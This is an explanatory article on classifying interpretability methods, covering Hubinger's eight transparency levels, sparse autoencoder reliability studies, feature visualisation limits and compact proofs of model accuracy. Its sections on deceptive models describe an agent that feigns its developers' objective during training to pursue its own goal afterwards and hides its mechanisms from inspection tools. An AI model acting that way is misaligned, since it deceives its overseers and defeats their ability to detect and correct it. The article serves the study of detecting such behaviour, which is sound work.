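# How interpretability methods are classified by strength of guarantee, training dynamics and adversarial robustness

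## What does the classification ask about a method?

Interpretability, which some sources call transparency, is the study of what a neural network computes internally. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, which a training procedure sets automatically. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that people specify how such models learn but not what they learn. Interpretability researchers try to find out what the models have learned.

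Barez and colleagues distinguish six orientations in interpretability research by their goals, assumptions and trade-offs. For instance, an "ambitious" orientation seeks a complete account of a model's mechanisms, while a "developmental" one studies how models learn. An older classification, published by AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger in June 2022, sorts methods into eight levels by how strong a claim they can support. The levels are based on three questions. Does the method cover the whole model or only parts of it? Does it explain only the finished model, or also the training that produced it? Does it stay accurate when further training, or a model that hides its own mechanisms, works against it?

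### What there is to read inside a network

A network's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. Large language models have billions of them. Each layer of a network takes in a list of numbers x, combines them using its weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. In the simplest case the new list is a = φ(Wx + b), where W and b are weights and φ is a fixed function such as "replace negative numbers with zero". The numbers in this new list are called activations, and they change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

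Training usually means gradient descent. The developer chooses a loss L, a number that is high when the model does badly on the training task. For each weight, the gradient of L gives how much the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The procedure then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for all the weights together and η for the size of the step. It repeats this many times, and no step takes later ones into account. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) describes this kind of process as local, meaning that each parameter changes to improve the objective given the current values of all the others. Any mechanism that lowers the loss can survive, including one that nobody intended.

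Suppose a developer trains a model to steer a character through mazes to the exit, and every training maze has a pile of gold coins at the exit. Gradient descent might build a mechanism that heads for exits or one that heads for coins, since both give the same low loss. Hubinger mentions a model that cares about gold coins only in passing, but the example is simple enough to illustrate the whole classification. "Cares about" is shorthand for having a mechanism that picks actions because they lead to coins. The weights determine whether the model has such a mechanism, but they aren't labeled with what they do.

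### The basic tools

Most methods look for features, which are properties of the input or of the computation that a model represents internally, often as a direction in its activations. Circuit analysis tries to work out how features connect. A researcher picks a set of connected components, works out what they compute together, and checks the account by altering or switching off some of them. Barez and colleagues trace the approach to a 2020 research programme that treated networks as features joined by understandable algorithms. One well-known result is the discovery of induction heads, components of language models that complete a repeated pattern by supplying "B" after "A B … A". In the maze model, circuit analysis might find a detector for round yellow objects that feeds into the choice of direction.

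A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read one property from a model's activations. In the late 2010s, researchers used probes to test whether a layer's activations held information such as a word's grammatical category or a sentence's length. If a probe reliably detects "coin ahead" from the maze model's activations, they contain that information, but the model may not use it to choose its path. Barez and colleagues warn that researchers still need to consider what they can conclude from the presence of information alone.

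Unlike probes, sparse autoencoders don't require anyone to decide beforehand what to look for. They address the problem that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite the first one's activations x as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary that it learns: x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where the d's are directions and nearly all the f's are zero for any given input. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) requires the dictionary to be much larger than the model's width (the length of its activation list) and the number of features active at once to be much smaller. Researchers then look at which inputs activate a feature and give it a name.

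The names deserve some caution because, as *Sparse Transformer* notes, nobody can verify whether a discovered feature belongs to the model or is an artefact of the rewriting without knowing the true features in advance. The size of the dictionary also affects which features are found. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, give the example of a "scientist" feature that splits, in a larger autoencoder, into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. So the answer to "does the maze model have a coin feature?" may depend on the dictionary size. Sparse autoencoders are also limited because they describe a layer's state but not what the layer does to it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) presents transcoders as the remedy. These are networks with sparse features that learn to imitate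 a whole layer's input-output behaviour. But the paper warns that an explanation can fail to match the model's real mechanism, and may then break down on unfamiliar data.

### Three routes to a readable model

Hubinger's scheme grew out of a question in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) about how an overseer could become confident that a model would never behave unacceptably, even on inputs that nobody can produce during testing. His hard case is a model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a large number that no one had factored. Testers cannot construct that input, but it may well appear after deployment. The overseer therefore has to look inside the model, and Hubinger listed three ways to make that possible: inspecting the trained model with interpretability tools, rewarding readability during training, or choosing an architecture (the layout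 of the network) that is easier to read.

*Transparency Trichotomy* (2021) compared these routes on three criteria. Scalability is how well a method works as parameters, computation and data increase. Gameability is how much less useful the method becomes once something optimises against it. Quality is how much understanding the method gives, and of what kind.

Inspection did poorly on scalability because at that time it meant people looking at weights and making judgement calls. In the image classifier InceptionV1, researchers had examined the 64 features of the first layer by hand and identified 28 of them as Gabor filters, which respond to edges at particular angles. This approach is impractical for billions of weights unless it is automated. Inspection can also be gamed about as easily as the human judgement it relies on, and the main threat anticipated in the essay was a deceptive model,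 a term defined below. The essay treated how much inspection could reveal as an empirical question.

Training for readability should scale more easily, since a penalty for being unreadable can apply to a model of any size. Its weak point is the metric, which must be a differentiable formula for gradient descent to use it. A formula simple enough to write down will probably capture only simple properties, so training can improve the score without making the model more readable. The essay's example is tree regularisation, which pushes a network to resemble a decision tree but, according to the essay, does not make it easier to interpret.

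*Transparency Trichotomy* found no readable architecture in 2021 that was competitive with ordinary networks. It also noted that models tend to become less readable as they grow. A person can follow a decision tree with five variables but not one with five million. The names of components can also mislead. The game-playing system MuZero has a component called a value network, but nothing in the training guarantees that this component computes only the value of a position.

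A developer can also combine the routes by training a network to form separate clusters, which people can then inspect one at a time. Work of this sort continues. The survey by Barez and colleagues has a section on interpretability by design, including training that forces most weights to zero.

A reader of the 2021 essay objected that it avoided the real difficulty, which was that nobody could define "understanding a model" clearly enough to rule out bad behaviour or to put optimisation pressure on it. The reader argued that we can recognise that certain features filter images and still fail to notice that someone had wired those filters into a search algorithm. The essay's author largely conceded the point and defended the three routes only as a useful framing. The objection is a good one, because a criterion such as "quality" covers how much understanding a tool provides but not what claims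 that understanding would justify. Hubinger's next distinction started to fill this gap.

### From parts to the whole model

In August 2021 Hubinger proposed a research programme around auditing games, in which one team plants a flaw in a model and another team must find it. He argued that open-ended exploration lets researchers understand some things about a model very well, while an audit forces them to ask how well they understand everything about it, including what information it lacks. He called the first best-case transparency and the second worst-case transparency.

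Partial insight and a worst-case guarantee differ in logical form, as *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (Hubinger, 2022) explains. "Neuron 10 in layer 8 detects cats" is about one named part, while "there is a neuron somewhere that detects cats" and its denial are about the whole model. For the maze model, a partial insight could be that a particular component responds to coins and raises the chance of turning towards them. A worst-case guarantee would be a justified claim that coin-seeking is present somewhere in the model, or that it is absent throughout. Hubinger includes properties that people can recognise but have no input to trigger, as with the model that waits for the factors of RSA-2048.

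The 2022 essay also rearranged the three routes. Hubinger set architecture aside because he expected it to help but not to be enough, kept inspection, and added explaining when and why training produces a mechanism. For the maze model, this means asking which training examples or which stretch of updates produced coin-seeking. He then asked whether a tool's readings stay accurate when a developer trains the model on them. Suppose a tool correctly detects that the model seeks gold coins, and the developer adds a penalty to the loss whenever the tool gives that reading. If the tool is robust to training, the reading disappears only when the coin-seeking does. Otherwise, gradient descent may find weights for which the tool reads "no coins" while the model still seeks them.

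### What counts as a deceptive model

The other source of opposition is the model itself. Hubinger uses "deceptive" in a narrow sense, taken from the account of deceptive alignment in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. A deceptive model has an objective different from the one its developers are training for, and it behaves well because it understands that it is being trained or tested and aims to pass. Being able to state falsehoods does not by itself make a model deceptive in this sense.

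The 2019 paper, which treated the phenomenon as hypothetical, sets three conditions:

- The model has an objective that extends across weight updates. Otherwise it has nothing to gain by influencing what the updates do.
- It can represent the fact that it is being selected for a particular objective, and has some idea what that objective is. Otherwise it has no reason to give anything up now.
- It expects the threat of modification to go away eventually, because training will end or because of something it does. Otherwise playing along never pays.

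The paper illustrates this with a small example in which an agent starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid. The developers want it to reach corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. It will run five times, and training can change it only after each of the first two runs. If it goes to B in the first run, training replaces its objective with reaching A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two runs, training leaves its objective unchanged, and it can reach B in the remaining three. An agent that knows all this can therefore reach B more often by appearing to share the developers' objective.

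The maze model fits the same pattern if there is a pile of coins at B. If a coin-seeking model is not deceptive, its behaviour will reveal its goal in any test where the coins are not at the exit. A deceptive one will still walk to the exit if it recognises the test, so the developers would have to find the mechanism without evidence from its behaviour.

### The eight levels

Hubinger's levels combine these distinctions. The table omits the word "transparency" from his name for each level.

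| Level | Question | What success would look like | The gold-coin case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Best-case inspection | Can researchers understand individual components? | For most trained models, a robust understanding of most of the main parts | Explaining a component that responds to coins |
| 2. Best-case training process | Can they understand how training unfolds? | A robust account of most of the main updates, intermediate models and developments | Explaining when and why that component appeared |
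| 3. Best-case robust-to-training | Do tools survive being trained on? | For most properties of parts, training a model to show the property to the tools gives a model that really has it | Training against a coin reading for that component really changes the component |
| 4. Worst-case inspection, non-deceptive models | Can they check properties of the whole model? | Reliably finding whether a structure is anywhere in a model that isn't trying to evade the tools | Establishing that coin-seeking is, or is not, anywhere in the model |
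| 5. Worst-case training process, non-deceptive models | Can they explain how such properties arise? | Reliably tracing a whole-model property to what caused it in training | Showing what in the training produced coin-seeking, wherever it sits |
| 6. Worst-case robust-to-training, non-deceptive models | Can they reliably stop a model from thinking in a certain way? | Training models to have chosen whole-model properties, as long as the models never become deceptive | Training out all coin-seeking, and not merely its visible signs |
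| 7. Worst-case training process, deceptive models | Can they detect deception as it develops? | Reliable findings about the whole model and its training even while the model tries to evade them | Catching a model that seeks coins and hides it |
| 8. Worst-case robust-to-training, deceptive models | Can they train deception away? | Findings about any model, even an evasive one, that stay true under training | Removing hidden coin-seeking from a model that is protecting it |

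In a footnote, Hubinger describes two axes that arrange his eight levels in a grid. One runs from inspecting a model, to explaining its training, to robustness under training. The other is how general the tools are, and runs from parts of a model, to whole models that are not deceptive, to whole models that are. The grid has nine cells, and the empty one is worst-case inspection of a finished deceptive model. Hubinger left it out because he thought it about as hard as level 7, and he suspected that the only real chance of understanding such a model is to watch how training produced it. The grid also separates resistance to gradient descent from resistance to a deceptive model, since they lie on different axes, so a tool may have either without the other.

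The guarantees at levels 4 to 6 hold only if the model is not deceptive, and a developer whose tools reach level 4 or 5 cannot tell whether it is. Hubinger suggested that developers with level 6 tools could get around this by training against a precursor of deception, such as planning far ahead, before any deception exists. This works only if the precursor is necessary for deception, and he acknowledged that deception might arise by another path.

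He called the list his own picture and expected it to be wrong in places. He presented each level as solved or unsolved only for convenience, since he thought researchers would solve pieces of several levels in a mixed order. Whether the lower levels must come first is a separate claim. In June 2022, he cited real results at level 1 and a few at level 2, called progress at level 3 "essentially nonexistent", and found very little at level 4.

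### Robust tools and readable models

Robustness to training is a property of a tool, while training-enforced interpretability, which was called the training route in 2019, means training a model so that tools can read it, whatever they then find. Hubinger separates the two in another footnote. Robust tools let a developer enforce a particular reading, whereas training for readability enforces only that the tools work.

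In the maze case, a developer who trains for readability wants any coin-seeking in the model to be easy to see, and accepts either answer. A developer who trains on the reading itself wants the answer to be "no coins", so the training rewards any change that produces that answer, whether or not the model still seeks coins. Success at the first task doesn't imply success at the second. A network made up of a few clean circuits may be easy to inspect when training ends, but its coin detector may still become invisible to the tool if the developer then penalizes the reading. Readability training has a similar weakness, because it also relies on a metric that gradient descent can satisfy in unintended ways.

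### The trouble with "best-case" and "worst-case"

Hubinger's distinction between best-case and worst-case interpretability is about how much of the model a claim covers. A commenter on his essay objected that the names are confusing and suggested "partial" and "comprehensive" instead. In computer science, the worst case normally means the input on which a program does worst, so readers who bring that meaning along will think worst-case interpretability is about difficult inputs. "Best-case" suggests luck or optimism, which "partial" avoids; Hubinger meant only that the researcher chooses which part of the model to study.

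The older word is still used for the claim about the whole model, though its meaning has shifted somewhat. Greenspan and colleagues use it in the title of their 2026 research agenda, where they look for tools that simplify a network's fine detail and come with bounds on how much the discarded detail could matter. Such a guarantee allows detail to be left out if someone can show that its effect is small.

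## Why does understanding parts of a model not show what is absent?

A researcher can learn what one component does by studying that component. One example is also enough to show that some component does X, but showing that none does requires searching the whole model. In the maze model, finding one circuit that steers towards coins proves that coin-seeking is present, but a researcher who has found a thousand circuits unrelated to coins still can't rule it out while parts of the model remain unexamined.

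Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe two approaches that roughly match these questions. One starts from components and identifies their roles. The other starts from a role, such as "detects coins", and looks for components that fill it. The second approach can be used to check for absence, but a failed search may mean either that the model lacks the concept or that the tool can't detect it. For example, Sharkey and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders trained on general text usually have no good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat data do. Anyone who relied on the autoencoders trained on general text could have concluded that the model had no such feature.

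### Parts, inputs and training runs

"The model doesn't seek coins" can be a claim about three different collections:

- The parts of one model: no component, and no combination of components, produces coin-seeking.
- Its possible inputs: there is no maze in which the model goes for the coins instead of the exit.
- The models that training could produce: no run of this training procedure gives a coin-seeking model, whatever the random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training).

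Hubinger's worst-case claims are about the parts of a model. Even a partial insight, though, usually includes an implicit claim about every input. For example, "this component detects coins" means that it responds to coins, and to little else, across all the mazes the model might encounter. Hubinger's *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* therefore oversimplifies slightly when it describes best-case properties as having no quantifiers (the logical terms for "every" and "some").

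Success with one collection only partly carries over to the others. The weights determine what a model does, so someone who understood every part and every interaction could in principle work out its behaviour on any input. But good behaviour on every input doesn't rule out a coin-seeking part that never changes an action. Neither result covers the next training run. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) complain in *Position* that most circuit analysis looks at a single model, often at a single moment in its training. When researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 Small, they typically don't know whether it exists in GPT-2 Medium or in a copy trained from another seed. That uncertainty is tolerable for a developer who releases one model, but not for one who retrains the model every month and wants to reuse an old audit.

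### Does logic explain the difficulty?

In a footnote, Hubinger compares his distinction to the arithmetical hierarchy, which logicians use to classify statements about whole numbers. A computer can check a statement at the bottom of the hierarchy with a finite calculation. Statements one level up include "for every n, φ(n)", where φ is a checkable property and n has no upper limit. Trying 0, 1, 2 and so on may refute such a statement but will never confirm it. Statements at higher levels alternate "for every" and "there is". Hubinger puts best-case properties at the bottom and worst-case properties on all the levels above.

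This doesn't work for a finite network, because the bottom level already allows bounded quantifiers. "For every n below 1,000, φ(n)" just abbreviates φ(0) ∧ φ(1) ∧ … ∧ φ(999), where ∧ means "and". If a model has a million features, then "no feature detects coins" is a million small statements joined by "and", on the same level as a statement about one feature. The number of possible inputs of a given length is also finite. A model that reads 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 has 50,000^1,000 possible inputs of that length, or about 10^4,699. Computers store weights with limited precision, so the number of possible trained models of a given size is finite too. A claim needs unbounded quantifiers only if it covers an unlimited range, such as inputs of any length.

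The logical level of a claim is therefore the wrong measure of how hard it is to check. Nobody will ever run 10^4,699 checks, even though the number is finite. The comparison does capture the asymmetry between refuting a claim and confirming it, but the obstacle is the number of checks required. Looking inside a model is appealing in large part because a million features is a far shorter list than 10^4,699 inputs.

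The hierarchy also applies only to statements in a formal language, but Hubinger's worst-case properties include some that people can recognize only when they see them. Nobody has written a formula φ for those properties, so a computer can't check them even over a short list of cases.

### Unread features and unchecked combinations

Suppose researchers have divided a model into 1,000,000 features and correctly labelled 99.9% of them, leaving 1,000 unlabelled. If coin-seeking depends on a single feature, and every feature is equally likely to be the one, the chance that it is unlabelled is 0.1%. But the unlabelled features are unlikely to be a random sample, because labellers will do the easy ones first and leave those that fire rarely or for no obvious reason until last.

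The 999,000 labelled features also form 999,000 × 998,999 / 2 pairs, or about 499 billion, and nobody has checked how the features in each pair act together. *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* raises the possibility that deception sits in parts of a model that researchers can't read, or in interactions between parts that they can. In the maze model, for example, one feature could represent "coins to the left" and another "exit to the left", with both correctly labelled and both affecting the choice of direction. If the two always fire together during training, their labels don't show which one determines the direction when only one fires, so they don't show whether the model seeks coins.

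A computer that checked a million pairs of features every second would finish in under six days. At the same speed, checking all combinations of three would take more than 5,000 years, so researchers need some reason to skip most combinations. One obvious reason is that few features are active at a time. If an input activates 64 features, they form only 2,016 pairs. But a researcher who checks only those pairs has covered only the combinations that occurred on the inputs tried, and other inputs may activate combinations that were never checked.

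### What the dictionary leaves out

The example assumed that the million features were the whole model. In practice, a sparse autoencoder only approximates the activations, and the remainder, called the reconstruction error, is unlabeled. To find out how much the error matters, researchers replace the real activations with the reconstruction and run the rest of the model. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers did this to GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million features, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation. The error therefore contained much of what GPT-4 had gained from the last 90% of its training computation. This doesn't mean that 90% of what GPT-4 does was missing, since a large difference in computation can correspond to a modest difference in loss.

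The error also has structure that the dictionary fails to capture. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which a linear formula predicted much of the error's size and direction from the original activations. Larger dictionaries reduce the error but require more compute, and in the extreme case they contain one feature per data point and explain nothing.

A small error wouldn't prove that the features are the right ones, either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial data with known features. They generated 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and made activations by adding about 20 of them at a time. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder, each with the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When all features were equally common, the TopK type recovered 99.9% of them. The other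 three explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but found almost none of the features; the BatchTopK type matched three out of 3,200.

In a second version, some features were much rarer than others, as in real models. All four types of autoencoder now explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. This is worrying for claims of absence, because a mechanism that matters only in unusual situations would be among the rare features that the autoencoders missed. Unlike real features, the artificial ones were independent of each other, but Korznikov and colleagues expect more realistic data to be harder.

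### Good labels on untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether researchers could judge a dictionary by how many of its features make sense, using networks with random weights. They took the Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. In other versions, they kept the trained word representations or used the models' weights from before training. As a control, they gave a trained model new random noise in place of each word, even when a word was repeated.

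They fitted autoencoders to each version and sampled 100 features from each. A large language model wrote an explanation for every feature, then used it to judge where in a text the feature had fired. In many settings the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones, while the control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was clearer for the smallest model. One feature of an untrained network fired on the word "trainers". Its explanation first described people who train others, although one of the top examples was about running shoes.

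The likely reason is that language already consists of distinct, fairly rare items, and a random network preserves much of this structure. Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how many different tokens activate each feature. In trained models, the features of later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, whereas in random models most responded to only one or a few. They argue that a good average score can't show that an autoencoder has found something of interest in a trained model, though they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing there.

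Korznikov and colleagues put randomness into the autoencoder instead, and fitted it to a trained model, Gemma-2-2B. Their partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones, and 0.73 on a test of editing facts, compared with 0.72. These figures are a bit weaker as evidence against autoencoders than they look, because the most successful version only had to keep each feature direction within about 37 degrees of its random start (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8), which leaves room for a good deal of learning. When the directions were completely frozen, the editing score fell to about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues blame the evaluation methods and don't reject autoencoders as such.

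### One network, many dictionaries

If a dictionary listed the features a model uses, a second attempt should produce the same list. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same network and data, changing only the autoencoders' random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if two separate measures matched it to the same counterpart, with a cosine of at least 0.7 on both. The pairs shared 42% of about 33,000 features for Pythia 160M and 30% of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B.

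They then trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia model, and about 35% of the features in each still appeared in none of the others. The automatic labeller could explain many of these features well, so any single run misses features that a person would have found informative. Larger dictionaries overlapped less between runs, while an older design with a different sparsity penalty was more stable. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary usefully divides up the activations but shouldn't be treated as a complete list of what the model uses.

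*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports more hopeful results. The researchers trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and a feature from one run reappeared in about 75% of the others on average. Most features reappeared either nearly always or nearly never. Removing the unstable ones did little harm to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as of the stable ones. The unstable features also occupied much the same region of activation space in every run. Different runs seem to describe that region with different features, much as two people can describe the same plane with different pairs of axes.

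Researchers have also found ways to make dictionaries more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several runs and built a new dictionary from those most likely to reappear, with almost no loss in reconstruction. *Aligned Training* (2026) changes the training method and reports much better agreement between seeds on Gemma 2 2B. It also disputes an earlier remedy, archetypal autoencoders, attributing their stability to a shared starting point. Some findings may not depend on the dictionary at all. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies small networks that solve physics equations. Matched features from different autoencoder seeds had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35, but a measure of how localised the features' causal effects were stayed stable.

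These results help with partial insight, since a feature found in 95 of 96 runs is unlikely to be an accident of one run. They help less with showing that a feature is absent, because all 96 runs could miss the same rare feature, as the artificial data suggest they might. "Little effect on average" is also weak reassurance, because a mechanism that activates only when the input contains the factors of RSA-2048 would have no effect on average either.

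### What a maximum leaves undetermined

Feature visualisation is an older method, used mostly on image models. It starts from random noise and adjusts the image until a chosen unit, such as a neuron, responds as strongly as possible. If the result looks like feathers, the researcher concludes that the unit detects feathers. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) asked what such images can guarantee.

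They treat a unit as a function f that turns an image x into a number between 0 and 1. An ideal visualisation gives the images with the highest and lowest responses, along with those two values, f_max and f_min. A "decoder" is any rule for predicting f(x) on other images from these four facts. One decoder ignores the images and always guesses the midpoint, (f_max + f_min)/2. They show in Proposition 1 that its error is never more than half the range, (f_max − f_min)/2.

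Theorem 1 states that no decoder can guarantee an error smaller than half the range. For every decoder and every f, there is another function f′ with exactly the same visualisation on which the decoder is wrong by at least that much somewhere. This holds for arbitrary functions, neural networks, networks trained in the ordinary way, piecewise linear functions and functions that only increase. Theorem 2 states that, unless the function is constant, no decoder can guarantee success even at the easier task of telling whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or to the minimum.

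Two functions can have the same extremes but very different values in between. For example, two functions of one number between 0 and 1 might both equal 0 at 0 and 1 at 1 and never decrease, but the first rises sharply near 0 and the second only near 1. At x = 0.5 the first is almost 1 and the second almost 0, so any single guess is off by about 0.5 or more for at least one of them. The extremes determine the values in between only under very strong assumptions, such as that the function is linear and has a single input, and with two or more inputs even linearity isn't enough.

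The theorems concern the worst image and the worst function that fits the facts, so they don't establish how well visualisations work for typical units. Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered image classifier, Inception-V1. They compared its layers' responses to real photographs of a class with their responses to the visualisation for that class. In the first two thirds of the network, these responses differed about as much as responses to photographs of unrelated things, and they grew more alike only in the last third. The researchers advise using visualisations for exploring and not for confirming. Even a claim about one component was too strong for the evidence, because it covered all inputs and was based on a picture of only one.

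### Ranking the support for a claim of absence

Researchers can offer several kinds of support for a statement such as "this model does not seek coins". From strongest to weakest:

1. A proof covers every case in a stated range and leaves no chance of error, provided that someone has defined coin-seeking formally. Compact proofs, which use an understanding of the mechanism to shorten the work, are the subject of the next section.
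2. A statistical bound has a known chance of being wrong. If testers draw n mazes at random and the model never goes for the coins, then with 95% confidence it does so in at most about 3/n of such mazes. After 3,000 clean tests, that is 0.1%.
3. A heuristic estimate is a calculation that relies on an unproved assumption, for instance that the parts nobody has analysed act independently. Mechanistic estimates, which start from the weights, can take in inputs that no tester would draw, but nobody can say for certain how far off they are.
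4. A measured detection rate is how often a tool found coin-seeking in models where someone had planted it. Nine successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%, and natural flaws may be harder to find than planted ones. Deception detectors usually have support of this kind.
5. A single example, such as one fully explained component, can prove that something is present. As support for absence it only crosses one candidate off the list.

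If a search finds no flaw, the probability that the model still has one depends on the tool's detection rate and on how likely the flaw was to begin with. Suppose one model in ten seeks coins and the tool never raises a false alarm. If the tool detects 90% of coin-seekers, a clean result lowers the probability from 10% to about 1%. If it detects only 56%, the probability is still almost 5%.

The ranking reflects how well the evidence supports each claim, and the claims differ in scope. Three thousand random tests give a valid bound, but they provide no evidence about whether a model has behavior triggered by the factors of RSA-2048. A rough estimate from the weights might provide some, so a developer worried about rare triggers could reasonably prefer it despite its lower rank.

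## What can be proved about a network from its weights?

The surest way to prove that a network does its task is to run it on every possible input. This takes no understanding of the network, but it becomes impossible once inputs are more than a few items long. Someone who knows how the network works might be able to write a shorter proof, because one argument can cover many inputs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using networks small enough to also check on every input and compare the results.

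Their networks receive four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and have to output the largest. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. Each network is a one-layer transformer, a simplified version of the design used in language models, with only about 8,300 parameters. Its main component is an attention head, which computes a weighted average of what the four numbers contribute. The researchers trained 151 of these networks from different random seeds, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

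### From an explanation to a proof

Gross and colleagues found that one network uses a simple mechanism, in which the attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its relative weight by about 3.4, so the maximum usually dominates the weighted average. Copying is unreliable only for numbers below about 7, which matters only when all four numbers are that small, as happens in about one list in 7,000. Measurements on the other networks showed the same pattern.

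The theorem has the form "accuracy ≥ b". Its proof consists of a program that computes b from the weights and a mathematical argument that b can't exceed the true accuracy of any network of this design. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. Since the argument holds for any weights, a developer who retrains the network only has to run the program again, which is an advantage over a circuit found in a single model.

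In the list 17, 5, 40, 23, the maximum is 40, and the network gives its answer from the position of the last number, 23. The other numbers, 17 and 5, can only do harm, by drawing attention away from 40 and adding their own contributions. Because the head computes a weighted average, the worst case occurs when these other numbers are all the same, as in 17, 17, 40, 23 or 5, 5, 40, 23. Such a simplified list contains at most three different numbers (the maximum, the last number and one other). Gross and colleagues prove a version of this worst-case claim, namely that if the network is right on all the simplified lists that match a given list, it is right on that list too. There are only 87,360 combinations of these numbers, each with a few possible arrangements, so the program has far fewer than 16.8 million cases to check.

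An even shorter proof treats all numbers well below the maximum as one group and assumes that the group's most harmful member is present, so it doesn't have to look at three numbers together. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
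| Check only two numbers at a time | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without the averaging trick below | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The averaging trick shows how much a bound can depend on how its terms are grouped. Suppose a program has to find the smallest possible value of f(x, y) + g(y, z) but can only vary two numbers at a time. It could minimise f and g separately and add the results, but then y may take one value in f and another in g. If f = y and g = −y, with y between 0 and 10, the true sum is always 0, but this method gives −10. The trick is to average g over z, move that average into f, and minimise what remains of g separately, which gives exactly 0 in this example. It works well when g depends mostly on y, and Gross and colleagues knew where to use it because they had studied the mechanism.

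They built 102 proof strategies, most of which were variants of the shorter kind. The three-number strategy also worked on longer lists. For 20 numbers, running the model on every list would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The shorter proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%.

### Does a better explanation give a better proof?

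Among proofs of similar length, those whose assumptions are closer to the truth seem to give tighter bounds. Many of the shorter proofs assume that attention depends on a single pattern, the size of the number attended to. In the average network this pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one, but the ratio varies. The bound tended to be tighter in networks with a higher ratio, where the assumption is more accurate. In the group of proofs with the clearest trend, the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound.

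Across all 102 strategies the relationship reverses, and proofs that use more of the explanation give looser bounds. Gross and colleagues attribute this to compression. A shorter proof leaves out more of the network and has to use worst-case bounds for the missing parts. A fair comparison therefore holds either the proof length or the bound fixed.

The networks get nearly all the lists right, so the gap between 99.92% and 95.3% comes from the explanation. The 95.3% bound still leaves almost 800,000 lists without a guarantee, and the proof could miss a fault that appeared on just one of them. A similar bound for the maze model would cover only its behaviour, so it couldn't rule out a coin-seeking component that never affects its path.

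### How the errors pile up

The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices (tables of numbers). Replacing the final product with one simple pattern causes only a small error. Gross and colleagues also tried simplifying each matrix before multiplying, which would take less computation. Each simplification again caused a small error, but the proof had to cover the case where all these errors combined in the most harmful way. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee on accuracy was worthless.

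The same thing happens in simple addition, where a hundred errors of +1 or −1 with random signs typically add up to about 10 in either direction, but a proof that doesn't use the signs has to allow for 100. In a network with many layers, later layers can also magnify earlier errors. Gross and colleagues could avoid the problem by multiplying out the matrices, but a compact proof is supposed to save that kind of work. They suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation of why the errors don't build up in practice.

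### Later compact proofs

A proof program that assumed the researcher's explanation was correct could certify a false bound. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) therefore require the lower bound to be valid whatever explanation the program receives. A wrong explanation can make the bound too low to be useful, but never higher than the true value.

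Wu and colleagues used compact proofs to compare rival explanations of the same networks. The networks' task was to combine two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 possible rearrangements, and so 14,400 pairs. Earlier researchers had disagreed about which algorithm such networks learn, and Wu and colleagues could get no useful bound from either of their explanations. Using their own explanation, they proved that 45% of the networks they trained were at least 95% accurate, in a third of the time that checking every pair would take. A poor bound for one of the other networks doesn't refute the explanation, because the proof may have been too crude. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a test for any mechanistic explanation, however the researcher arrived at it, with the tightness of the bound measuring the explanation's accuracy and the length of the proof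 measuring its simplicity.

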